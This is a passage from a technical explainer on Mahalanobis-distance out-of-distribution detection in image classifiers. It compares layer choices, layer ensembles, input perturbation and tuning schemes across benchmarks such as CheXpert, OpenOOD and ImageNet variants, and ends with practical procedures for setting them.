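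Averaging each channel over positions discards spatial arrangement. In an early layer, where each activation depends on a small patch, cutting an image into patches and shuffling them would barely change the averages. Averaging also dilutes local anomalies. If an object covers 5% of the positions and raises a channel by 3 there, the channel's average rises by only 0.15. That adds 9 to the squared distance if the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 across training images, and 0.09 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

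Some methods keep more local information. *XOOD* (2022) computes a regularised Mahalanobis distance on each layer's extreme activations, which a small object can affect even when it barely changes the average. The Covid-19 lesion detector fitted its Gaussian to features of image patches. Both methods are worth considering when the anomalies are likely to be small.

The position within a block also matters. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the score generally worked better on features taken after a ReLU than on those from the convolution and normalisation just before it. Averaging over positions may explain this. A channel that is +1 at half the positions and −1 at the other half averages 0, just like a channel that is 0 everywhere. After a ReLU, their averages are 0.5 and 0.

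A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Many of these models add a class token, which collects information from the patches and feeds the final layer. The builder can use the class token or average the patch tokens. *OODformer* (2021) uses the class token after the model's own layer normalisation, whereas *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) averages the tokens at each layer. The natural choice at the penultimate layer is the vector the classifier reads. The average is safer at early layers, because the class token enters the first block as the same learned vector for every image and has had little chance to collect information from the patches. Averaging the tokens loses position much as averaging a convolutional map does, though some positional information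 can survive because a transformer adds it to the tokens.

### The block-by-block curves of 2018

Lee and colleagues were the first to plot this detector's performance against depth. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, fitted class means and a shared covariance at each basic block, and measured each block's AUROC on four kinds of test input: TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet), LSUN (photographs of scenes), SVHN street numbers, and CIFAR-10 images altered by DeepFool, an attack that makes small changes to an image to change its predicted class.

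Lee and colleagues found that earlier blocks often separated TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool images from in-distribution data better than the last block did. They did not list SVHN as an example. They reported similar trends on a ResNet.

An early layer may have detected the TinyImageNet and LSUN images partly by the effects of resizing, because photographs in both sets have to be shrunk to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels, which changes their fine texture. The curves show that detection can vary widely with depth, but they are weaker evidence that early layers recognise new kinds of object.

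Lee and colleagues concluded that a detector should use all the layers and learn a weight for each one from examples of unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. That works if one set of weights suits the anomalies that arrive later, an assumption that Anthony and Kamnitsas tested.

### Chest X-rays and the type of anomaly

Their data came from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. In the first experiment they trained a ResNet-18 on 90% of the images to tell scans with an enlarged heart from scans with a collapsed lung. They used the other 10% as familiar test images, and copies of those images with a synthetic object pasted at a random position as unfamiliar ones. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network, including each convolution, normalisation, ReLU and pooling step, and averaged the AUROC over three training runs. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they estimated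 a separate covariance for each class.

Grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image were easier to detect when they were larger. Earlier layers detected them better, and the penultimate layer did poorly. For a white ring, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. The layer weights that best detected one object made detection of the other worse.

For a test on real scans, they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal images by hand to separate pacemakers from other devices. One model learned to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from scans without devices, with pacemaker scans as the unfamiliar images. Another learned the same task from men's scans only, with women's scans as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for each score, averaged over five train–test splits.

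| Score | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG-16 | Unseen sex, ResNet-18 | Unseen sex, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.4 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Equal-weight sum over layers | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| The same sum without the penultimate layer | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Best single layer | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

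The penultimate layer did slightly worse than the softmax baseline in all four columns, and leaving it out of the sum improved the result every time. The last row is an upper bound because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the test anomalies to pick the best layer.

Their broader claim is that different anomalies need different depths, so no single layer or weighting is optimal. The results on synthetic objects support this well, but those on real scans support it less. In the ResNet-18, the best positions were the 51st operation for pacemakers and the 44th for unseen sex, but in the VGG-16 they were the 40th and 43rd, which are close together. A single layer could also be nearly as good as the best layer for each anomaly, even if it is optimal for neither.

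Their last experiment gives some idea of how much a compromise reduces detection performance. They split the ResNet-18 at its downsampling steps into four branches and built one detector per branch. Each detector standardised its layers' scores by their mean and standard deviation on the training images, then summed them. Without standardisation, wide layers would dominate the sum, since a layer's average squared distance equals its number of features. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes dividing each layer's score by its number of channels instead. The fourth branch worked best for detecting pacemakers, and the third worked best for detecting patients of a sex not seen in training.

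They then flagged an image if any of the four detectors did. Across both tasks, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar images) of 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for an equal-weight sum without the penultimate layer and 68.1% for a sum with optimised weights. But they chose the four thresholds for these tasks by grid search, so the gain of three to four points is also an upper bound. When the anomalies are unknown, four detectors that each reject 5% of familiar images could together reject up to 20%. To keep the total within 5%, each could reject only about 1.25%, which makes each one less sensitive.

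### Why most work settled on the penultimate layer

These results come from small networks with two classes. Meanwhile, detection on standard image benchmarks was moving to large pretrained models, whose penultimate features worked very well. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 21,000 classes) and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score on its pre-logit features separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 96%, against a previous best of 85%. The two datasets differ in little but their classes, so late layers suit this near-OOD test and early layers have little to detect.

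Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, cite a 2023 benchmark in which methods using pre-logit features did best, particularly after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k. In their own experiments, they found that the type of pretraining strongly affects which method works well.

The penultimate layer is also convenient because it requires one covariance matrix and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, whereas learned layer weights need such examples or a substitute. *MahaVar* (2026) still defines the standard detector on penultimate features, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) includes both the single-layer version and the layer ensemble as baselines. According to *Leveraging Intermediate Representations* (2025), detectors that use earlier layers mostly do so to improve a score that still comes from the logits.

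Some recent evidence supports the default. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested zero-shot detectors, which classify images without training on the particular classes, and computed class probabilities from each layer. Most architectures did best near the final layer, and using a single intermediate layer gave at most small, inconsistent gains. These were softmax-type scores, though, and Mahalanobis distance may work best at a different layer.

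The evidence against using the penultimate layer by default comes mainly from images unlike ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues tested the 2018 detector on several kinds of image, using either the penultimate layer alone or an ensemble of layers. The penultimate layer had an AUROC of 89.8% with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, but 78.1% with tissue slides and 73.7% with endoscopy video. The ensemble reached 96.9% on the slides and 98.5% on the video, but only 54.4% on ImageNet. Its weights, learned from OOD examples, were largest for shallow layers on some shifts in the slides, intermediate layers on some in the video and deep layers on ImageNet. They also differed between two near-OOD test sets for the same ImageNet model. Anthony and Kamnitsas had found the same pattern in a single small network, and these results extend it to several fields of imaging.

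*TrustMix* (2026) found that, in deeper architectures, an unweighted average of the distances at each block gave a better signal than the distance at the last layer alone. This average needs no outliers for tuning, but it gives every block the same influence, including blocks that carry little signal. Three recent methods try to use several layers more selectively, also without tuning on outliers.

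### Using several layers without examples of anomalies

*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) mixes the features of a pretrained transformer's layers using calculated importance weights, then computes a Mahalanobis distance on the mixed features. This requires all layers to have the same width, which is true of a standard vision transformer but not of most convolutional networks. Hossain and colleagues, who compare against this method, instead describe it as a sum of separate layer distances with weights based on variance.

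Combining features across layers before computing the distance can give a different score from computing a distance at each layer and averaging the results. Suppose one feature has variance 1 at each of two layers, and an input deviates from the mean by +1 at the first and −1 at the second. With equal weights, the combined deviation is 0, so the input looks ordinary, while the average of the two distances is 1. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the order of operations in the released code.

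Hossain and colleagues reproduce results from the original paper for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, X-Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 94.3% and an FPR95 of 25.5%. The plain penultimate score had 87.3% and 56.5%, and Mahalanobis++, which scales feature vectors to length one, had 89.8% and 46.9%. But for X-Mahalanobis the model was also fine-tuned on the familiar data, which took about 29 hours by Hossain and colleagues' measurement. The other methods used the model unchanged, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra layers.

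**MM++.** Hossain and colleagues leave the model unchanged and choose layers by how sharply the features compress from one to the next. The steps are:

1. At each layer, scale the feature vectors to length one and estimate the shared covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
2. Divide the D variances along the principal directions by their sum, so that they become proportions p₁, …, p_D. Compute the entropy H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is high when the variance is spread evenly and low when a few directions hold most of it.
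3. Divide by the width to get the entropy density H/D, and subtract each layer's density from that of the layer before.
4. Keep the penultimate layer, plus the K − 1 other layers with the largest positive drops. The default is K = 2, so one extra layer.
5. Join the selected vectors end to end, fit class means and one shared covariance to the result, and use the smallest distance as the score.

To illustrate steps 2 and 3, suppose a layer has four equal variances. Its entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 and its density is 0.35. If the next layer's four proportions are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its entropy is 0.17 and its density is 0.04, so density drops by about 0.3.

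Dividing by D is meant to make layers of different widths comparable, but it introduces a bias. Entropy can be at most ln D, so the density falls as a layer widens even if nothing has been compressed. With equal variance in every direction, the density is 0.048 for 96 features and 0.027 for 192. In Swin-T, a transformer whose width doubles between stages, the choice of layer under this rule may therefore depend partly on where the width changes. In a standard vision transformer, all blocks have the same width, so this problem doesn't arise.

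Step 5 can detect unusual combinations of features across layers that separate layer distances miss. Suppose one feature at each of two layers has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally unusual at each layer alone, and adding the two distances gives 8 for both. The joint distance is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second, because the two features almost never differ by that much in the training data.

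The main tests used ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC on NINCO, which contains images of classes that are not in ImageNet, and on ImageNet-C, which contains images of ImageNet classes with corruptions such as blur and noise.

| Model | NINCO: plain score | NINCO: Mahalanobis++ | NINCO: MM++ | ImageNet-C: plain score | ImageNet-C: Mahalanobis++ | ImageNet-C: MM++ |
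|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
| EVA02-S14 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 82.1 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Swin-T | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 86.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 82.5 |

Compared with Mahalanobis++, the extra layer raised the AUROC on corrupted images by 3 to 14 points. On new classes, it changed the AUROC little for three models and lowered it by 6 points for the fourth, the vision transformer EVA02-S14. On OpenImage-O, another set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, EVA02-S14's AUROC fell from 96.1% to 87.5%.

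Hossain and colleagues call ImageNet-C and three similar sets near-OOD, but these sets mostly show ImageNet's own classes under changed conditions. High scores on them mean that the detector responds to changes in the image, which is useful if the classifier fails on such images and a nuisance otherwise. MM++ had an average AUROC of 76.0% across these four sets and 33 models, compared with 73.5% for Mahalanobis++. On seven of the eight DeiT3 models, MM++ scored up to half a point lower than Mahalanobis++. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the strong data augmentation in DeiT3's training makes the intermediate layers resemble the final one, so the intermediate layers add little.

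Most of the joint fit's gain over the penultimate layer depended on shrinkage. On ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16, the penultimate layer alone had an AUROC of 74.9%, while the joint fit had 76.1% with a pseudo-inverse and 84.4% with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. At the penultimate layer of the same model, with ImageNet as the familiar data, shrinking the covariance changed the AUROC by at most 0.05 points. The joint covariance probably has directions with almost no variance, where even slight shrinkage has a large effect. Sampling noise is a less likely cause, because the joint vector has only 1,536 features, far fewer than the number of training images.

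Using more layers did not reliably improve the AUROC, which rose from K = 1 to K = 2, fell at K = 3 and rose again for larger K. Fitting took about 55 seconds, compared with 16 for Mahalanobis++.

**Evenly spaced layers.** Krumpl and colleagues avoid selecting layers. Their method, PRISM, takes the output of each stage of a convolutional network, or of regularly spaced transformer blocks, averages each output into a vector, scales each vector to length one, and joins them. It then projects the joined vector onto 512 principal directions, computes the usual class distance there, and multiplies this distance by a second term that measures how much of the joined vector lies outside those directions.

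The method used the same settings for every dataset. Averaged over natural, medical and industrial images, the class distance alone had an AUROC of 92.2%, compared with 87.0% for the plain penultimate score and 88.4% for Mahalanobis++. Adding the second term raised this to 93.5%. On ImageNet alone, the full method did about as well as the penultimate score (90.0% against 89.8%), so the gain came from the other kinds of image. The extra scoring added less than 1% to inference time for batches of 16 or more images.

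### A procedure for unknown anomalies

With no knowledge of the anomalies, a builder can still find out which kinds a layer misses.

1. Fit the detector on the penultimate features and keep it as the reference.
2. Fit it again at three or four evenly spaced earlier layers, averaging over positions or tokens and using shrinkage.
3. Make several kinds of stand-in anomaly. Some should change the image but keep its content, such as blur, noise or a pasted square on held-out familiar images. Others should change the content but keep the style, such as classes from a similar dataset that the model never saw.
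4. Compute the AUROC of every layer on every kind of stand-in, and compare layers by their worst result. An average can hide a kind of anomaly that the layer misses completely.
5. If the penultimate layer is within a few points of the best on every kind that matters, keep it alone. Otherwise add one intermediate layer, with a joint covariance as in MM++, and confirm that detection of new classes hasn't dropped.
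6. Repeat the comparison on a kind of stand-in that played no part in the choice.

Stand-in anomalies should be used only to choose between a few simple options. Fitting a weight for each layer to them would tie the detector to those particular anomalies, which is why the layer ensemble failed on ImageNet. If no stand-ins are available, the evidence favours the penultimate layer of a large pretrained model when the main worry is new classes, and evenly spaced layers joined together when the main worry is changes in equipment or image quality.

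Mahalanobis distance computed on features from too late a layer tends to miss changes that are obvious to a person, such as a foreign object in an X-ray, and its AUROC on them is no better than that of the maximum softmax probability. In that case the features no longer contain information about the change, so a better covariance estimate won't help.

If the layer is too early, the familiar images the detector flags are often dark, blurred or heavily compressed, even though the classifier labels them correctly. The AUROC on new classes in the same style is close to 50%. The nearest-class-mean rule from the previous section can quickly check for this. If its accuracy at a layer is near chance, the class means there are almost identical, and the score is little more than a distance to the overall mean.

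If the detector catches a pasted square covering 10% of the image but misses the same square at 5%, this suggests a problem with spatial averaging, and extreme activations or patch-level Gaussians may work better than another layer. If the AUROC varies widely between neighbouring layers, the covariance is worth checking first. When it is nearly singular, as Gomes and colleagues found at one depth of their DenseNet, a poor result could come from numerical error rather than the layer's depth.

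## Combining layers and perturbing the input

The Mahalanobis detector that beat ODIN in 2018 moved the input slightly towards the nearest class before measuring its distance. It did this at several layers and added up the layer scores with learned weights. Much of the published gain depended on the data used to choose the size of the move and the layer weights.

### The 2018 algorithm step by step

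The builder first fits class means and a shared covariance at each of L layers. Lee and colleagues used the end of every dense or residual block. The builder also chooses a step size ε and one weight α_ℓ for each layer ℓ. Write D_ℓ,c(x) for the Mahalanobis distance from the features of input x at layer ℓ to the mean of class c. For a new input x, steps 1 to 3 run once per layer:

1. Find the nearest class, ĉ = argmin_c D_ℓ,c(x).
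2. Compute the gradient of D_ℓ,ĉ(x) with respect to every pixel value, keep only its signs, and step against them: x̂_ℓ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D_ℓ,ĉ(x)).
3. Run x̂_ℓ through the network up to layer ℓ. The layer's score is the smallest distance to any class mean, S_ℓ = min_c D_ℓ,c(x̂_ℓ).
4. After the last layer, return the weighted sum S = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ S_ℓ.

Step 2 starts from the original image for each layer, so five layers produce five different perturbed images. Step 3 searches all the classes again because the perturbation can bring the input closer to a different class mean. The gradient of the squared distance is 2JᵀΣ̂⁻¹(z − μ̂), where z is the feature vector, μ̂ is the nearest class mean and J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Deep-learning libraries can compute it automatically.

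Taking the sign means that every pixel value moves by exactly ε, however small its gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make adversarial images, uses the same kind of step to raise the classifier's error. Here the step is meant to reduce the input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to in-distribution and OOD validation images. It models the probability that an image is OOD as 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_ℓ α_ℓ S_ℓ)), with b and α_ℓ chosen to best fit the labels. Lee and colleagues expected a layer that doesn't help to get a weight near zero. The weights also correct for the larger distances of wide layers. They can be negative, which is a weakness.

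### How moving every input closer can separate them

A small enough step lowers the distance of every input, familiar or not. To first order, the drop is the step size ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Detection can improve if the distance drops more for familiar inputs. If a familiar input goes from 500 to 440 and an unfamiliar one from 600 to 580, the gap grows from 100 to 140. Liang and colleagues argued that ODIN's perturbation helps because the gradients of its softmax score tend to be larger for familiar inputs.

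Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found the opposite for the Mahalanobis score. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the perturbation moved the penultimate features of street-number images farther than those of CIFAR-10 images. With a small ε, their distances therefore fell more, which works against detection. As ε grew, the average distance of the street-number images reached a minimum and then rose much faster than that of the CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 0.01, the average distance was still below its starting value for CIFAR-10 and far above it for the street numbers.

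The street-number images overshoot the class mean, as a toy network with one input value and one feature can show. The nearest class mean is 0 and the feature's variance is 1. A familiar input has feature value 1, where the feature changes by 10 per unit of input. An unfamiliar input has feature value 3, where the feature changes by 100.

| ε | Distance of the familiar input | Distance of the unfamiliar input |
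|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 49 |

At ε = 0.03, the unfamiliar input looks more familiar than the familiar one, and at ε = 0.1 the two are much farther apart than without a perturbation. If the network were equally sensitive to both inputs, ε = 0.1 would reduce the unfamiliar input's distance from 9 to 4, and the gap between the two inputs would shrink from 8 to 4.

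The benefit of the perturbation therefore depends on the network and the data. Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the analysis for other networks and datasets and found several pairs for which it didn't help. In some of them, the features of familiar inputs moved farther than those of unfamiliar ones, as Liang and colleagues had described for ODIN.

Lee and colleagues also tested the detector on images they generated by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The full detector separated them from real test images better than the softmax baseline and ODIN did, and Lee and colleagues found the perturbation very useful for this. Overshooting may explain why, since an image made by minimising the distance is already near a minimum and a further step of fixed size probably moves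 it away.

### What the extra passes cost

The plain score needs one forward pass through the network. When the score uses only the penultimate layer, perturbing the input adds a backward pass down to the pixels and a second forward pass. A backward pass that computes only the input's gradient takes about as many multiplications as a forward pass, so scoring with the perturbation takes about three times as many as the plain score.

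A single forward pass produces the features of all L layers, so combining layers without perturbing the input adds almost no computation. With the perturbation, each layer also needs its own backward pass and its own second forward pass through the part of the network up to that layer. If the layers divide the network into equal amounts of work, and a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to 1 + 2(1 + 2 + … + L)/L = L + 2 full forward passes, or seven for five layers.

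The system must also store activations for the backward pass and use a version of the model that supports gradients, which the deployed version may not. The network must stay in evaluation mode, because otherwise batch normalisation would make each image's gradient depend on the other images in the batch.

### What each addition contributed in 2018

Lee and colleagues also tested each addition separately when they compared detectors on street numbers using the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The table adds those results and the TNR at 95% TPR (100% minus FPR95).

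| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Plain Mahalanobis score | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| With input perturbation | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| With layer ensemble | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| With both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The plain Mahalanobis score beats the softmax baseline but does clearly worse than ODIN, so the full method's lead over ODIN comes from combining layers and perturbing the input. Either addition alone cuts the share of street-number images accepted as in-distribution from 45.5% to about 8%. Together they cut it to 3.6%, so they catch some of the same images.

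Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and the three improved Mahalanobis detectors on images of street numbers. This gave these detectors an advantage over the plain score, which has no settings to tune.

Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2, including 0, which turns the perturbation off. They tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 images from the familiar data and 1,000 from the OOD dataset. These were separate from the test images but came from the same datasets, so a detector tested on street numbers had already been tuned on 1,000 images of them. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized ODIN* that this procedure gives a different ε and a different set of weights for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. A deployed detector can use only one ε and one set of weights.

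### Tuning on adversarial images instead

Someone building a detector might not have OOD examples, so Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with FGSM images, which require only the classifier and its own data. The table shows TNR at 95% TPR for six of their 18 pairs of model and OOD dataset, including the five in which the Mahalanobis detector's TNR fell the most.

| Model | OOD data | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
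|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | SVHN | 40.2 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 70.5 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 40.3 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | SVHN | 26.7 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 | 12.2 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 90.9 | 33.5 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 90.9 | 31.6 | 56.6 |

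Lee and colleagues claimed that their detector keeps its performance when tuned this way. That is true for 13 of the 18 pairs, where it lost less than five points or gained. In the other five it lost 20 points or more, falling from 91.9% to 41.9% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet tested on street numbers.

They also argued that the detector still beats ODIN when both are tuned on adversarial images, and in their results it did so for all 18 pairs, in both TNR and AUROC. The margin was sometimes tiny. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet and LSUN, the AUROC was 82.3% against ODIN's 81.9%, and ODIN had the larger area under the precision-recall curve with familiar images as the positive class (82.1% against 70.3%).

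ODIN is also a weak comparison when it is tuned on FGSM images. These images are designed to change the softmax output, which ODIN uses to compute its score, so they are a misleading guide to how ODIN behaves on ordinary unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-100 ResNet was tested on street numbers, ODIN tuned on FGSM rejected 12.2% of them, fewer than the untuned softmax baseline.

A stronger claim in the same paper is that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. By TNR, this holds for 15 of the 18 pairs. The three exceptions are all CIFAR models tested on street numbers, and in the worst one the Mahalanobis detector scores 41.9% and ODIN 62.7%. By AUROC, the Mahalanobis detector is better on 13 pairs, tied on one and worse on four.

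Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the FGSM tuning with an implementation based on the original code. Their DenseNet results were close to those of Lee and colleagues, but their ResNet results differed widely. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet tested on street numbers, their AUROC was 67.5%, compared with 95.5% in the original and 93.9% for the plain score, which needs no tuning. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet tested on street numbers, their AUROC was higher than the original, at 93.2% compared with 84.4%. These differences are large enough that a builder can't assume adversarial tuning will improve on the plain score.

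### Tuning on one OOD dataset and testing on another

Kamoi and Kobayashi also tuned the full detector on one OOD dataset and tested it on the others. Their CIFAR-100 ResNet gave the worst results (AUROC, with each row a detector tuned on different data):

| Tuned on | Tested on SVHN | Tested on TinyImageNet | Tested on LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.4 | 58.4 | 43.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
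| LSUN | 92.5 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| FGSM images | 93.2 | 76.3 | 65.4 |

A Mahalanobis detector tuned on street numbers was almost useless on TinyImageNet and LSUN. Lee and colleagues had measured 77.2% and 75.8% on these datasets for the softmax baseline with a CIFAR-100 ResNet, so the detector tuned on the wrong anomalies did much worse than the baseline. ODIN tuned on street numbers also did poorly, with 57.0% on TinyImageNet and 51.7% on LSUN.

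An AUROC of 43.4% means the detector tended to rank LSUN images as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images. A negative layer weight could cause this. Suppose familiar images have average distances of 100 at an early layer and 500 at a late one, while images of street numbers, which are smooth, average 60 and 540. Weights of −1 and +1 separate the two groups well, with sums of 400 and 480. A photograph with a lot of fine texture might have distances of 250 and 560. It is farther from the class means than familiar images at both layers, but its sum is only 310, so the detector ranks it as more familiar.

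The failure affected only some networks. After tuning on street numbers, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet still reached 96.5% on TinyImageNet and 98.4% on LSUN, but the CIFAR-10 ResNet fell to 87.8% and 86.1%, and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet to 71.9% and 68.8%. Networks trained on street numbers and tuned on CIFAR-10 lost almost nothing, scoring at least 99.7%, but telling digits from photographs is easy.

Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. Detectors tuned on TinyImageNet or LSUN scored above 90% on street numbers for all four CIFAR models, and they transferred almost perfectly between TinyImageNet and LSUN. The transfer result between those two sets is weaker than it looks, because images in both carry the resizing effects mentioned in the previous section. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, excluded the resized versions of both sets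 because their obvious artifacts make detection trivial.

An experiment by Hsu and colleagues suggests how much the Mahalanobis detector relies on resizing artifacts. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, its AUROC was 96.6% for resized LSUN images but 81.2% for cropped ones. The softmax baseline scored about the same on both, at 78.2% and 78.6% respectively.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that adding ODIN's score as an input to the logistic regression made transfer more reliable. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet tuned on street numbers, the AUROC rose from 87.8% to 98.3% on TinyImageNet and from 86.1% to 98.4% on LSUN. The CIFAR-100 ResNet improved less, reaching 65.5% on TinyImageNet and 51.9% on LSUN. When they tuned on FGSM images instead, adding ODIN's score sometimes made detection worse. For example, the CIFAR-10 ResNet's AUROC on street numbers fell from 67.5% to 38.2%.

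### Tuning without any outliers

Hsu and colleagues removed outliers from the tuning altogether. They gave every layer the same weight and chose ε using only held-out familiar images, by taking the value that made those images look most familiar on average. In terms of distances, the rule is

ε* = argmin_ε Σᵢ S(x̂ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the held-out familiar images and x̂ᵢ is image i after a perturbation of size ε. The rule needs no class labels beyond those used to fit the Gaussians. They tried six values from 0.0025 to 0.08, each about double the last. They report that the chosen ε improved or at least preserved detection for several scores, including the Mahalanobis score.

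The rule works well for the overshooting that Kamoi and Kobayashi described. In the toy example, it would pick ε = 0.1, where the familiar input reaches its minimum. By then, the more sensitive unfamiliar input has moved far past its own minimum. But the rule uses no unfamiliar inputs, so it can't detect when they are less sensitive than familiar ones.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the outlier-free detector rejected 90.6% of street-number images, almost the same as the 90.8% that Lee and colleagues reported after tuning on such images. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it rejected 43.3%, compared with 82.5% for the original detector. The drop on resized photographs was much smaller, from 86.6% to 82.0% for TinyImageNet.

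The results were much worse on DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on real photographs of 173 classes, then tested it on photographs of other classes and on sketches, infographics and quick drawings of both the known and the new classes. The Mahalanobis detector scored below ODIN on all seven of these sets and below the softmax baseline on six. On photographs of new classes, its AUROC was 53.6%, against 75.1% for the baseline and 69.9% for ODIN. It was near-perfect only on random noise. The lead over ODIN that Lee and colleagues found doesn't extend to every kind of image. Because the detector used both the sum over layers and the perturbation, this test doesn't show whether one of them or the distance itself caused the poor results.

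The OpenOOD benchmark compared the 2018 layer ensemble with the single-layer score. Zhang and colleagues provide OOD images for tuning detectors, drawn from classes that don't occur in the test sets. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on the other three datasets.

| Training data | Near-OOD: softmax | Near-OOD: single layer | Near-OOD: layer ensemble | Far-OOD: softmax | Far-OOD: single layer | Far-OOD: layer ensemble |
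|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 84.2 | 60.4 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3 | 61.9 | 54.3 | 90.1 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 | 55.4 | 49.7 | 85.2 | 74.3 | 67.5 |

The ensemble is worse than the single layer in all eight comparisons, and both are worse than the softmax baseline. These 2023 results are for convolutional networks, and the single-layer score does much better on large pretrained transformers. But they are still strong evidence against using the 2018 ensemble for ordinary photographs.

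The ensemble can still help in medical imaging. In one of the tests in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), it raised the average near-OOD AUROC from the single layer's 63.2% to 91.8% and lowered the FPR95 from 83.9% to 25.4%. The AUROC was about 99% or higher on five of the seven near-OOD groups but only 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two. The ensemble also separated the training images almost perfectly (99.2%) from images that the benchmark counts as familiar but that were taken under different conditions. It appears to respond strongly to where an image came from, so it would raise many false alarms at a hospital whose images differ only in appearance.

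### What is still worth using, and how to set it

The learned layer weights are the riskiest part of the 2018 method. They make sense only when the builder has real examples of the anomalies the system will meet, such as scans from a known faulty machine. Even then, a few precautions help:

- Collect several kinds of anomaly, fit the weights on all but one kind, and measure the AUROC on the kind left out. Repeat this for each kind.
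- Constrain the weights to be zero or positive. In the example with smooth street numbers, the early layer would then get a weight of zero, and the textured photograph would score as unfamiliar.
- Compare the result with the plain penultimate score and the softmax baseline on the same left-out kind, and drop the ensemble if it loses to either.

Without such examples, it is safer to combine layers using only familiar data, as in the methods of the previous section.

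The perturbation is easier to keep because it has only one setting, and familiar data can supply it. Its value for current models is uncertain, however. The experiments that isolate its effect used small convolutional networks on 32 × 32 images, which may not predict how it affects a large pretrained transformer. It is worth trying if the system can afford about three times the computation:

1. Take familiar inputs that played no part in fitting the Gaussians, and compute the sign of the gradient at the penultimate layer once for each input.
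2. Score the inputs with ε = 0 and with each of the six values that Hsu and colleagues used. The signs don't change with ε, so each extra value costs only one forward pass per input.
3. Choose the ε with the lowest average score. If the lowest average could lie between two values of the grid, Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen ε to avoid overshooting.
4. Compare the chosen ε with ε = 0 on several kinds of stand-in anomaly, and keep the perturbation only if it helps on most kinds and badly hurts none.

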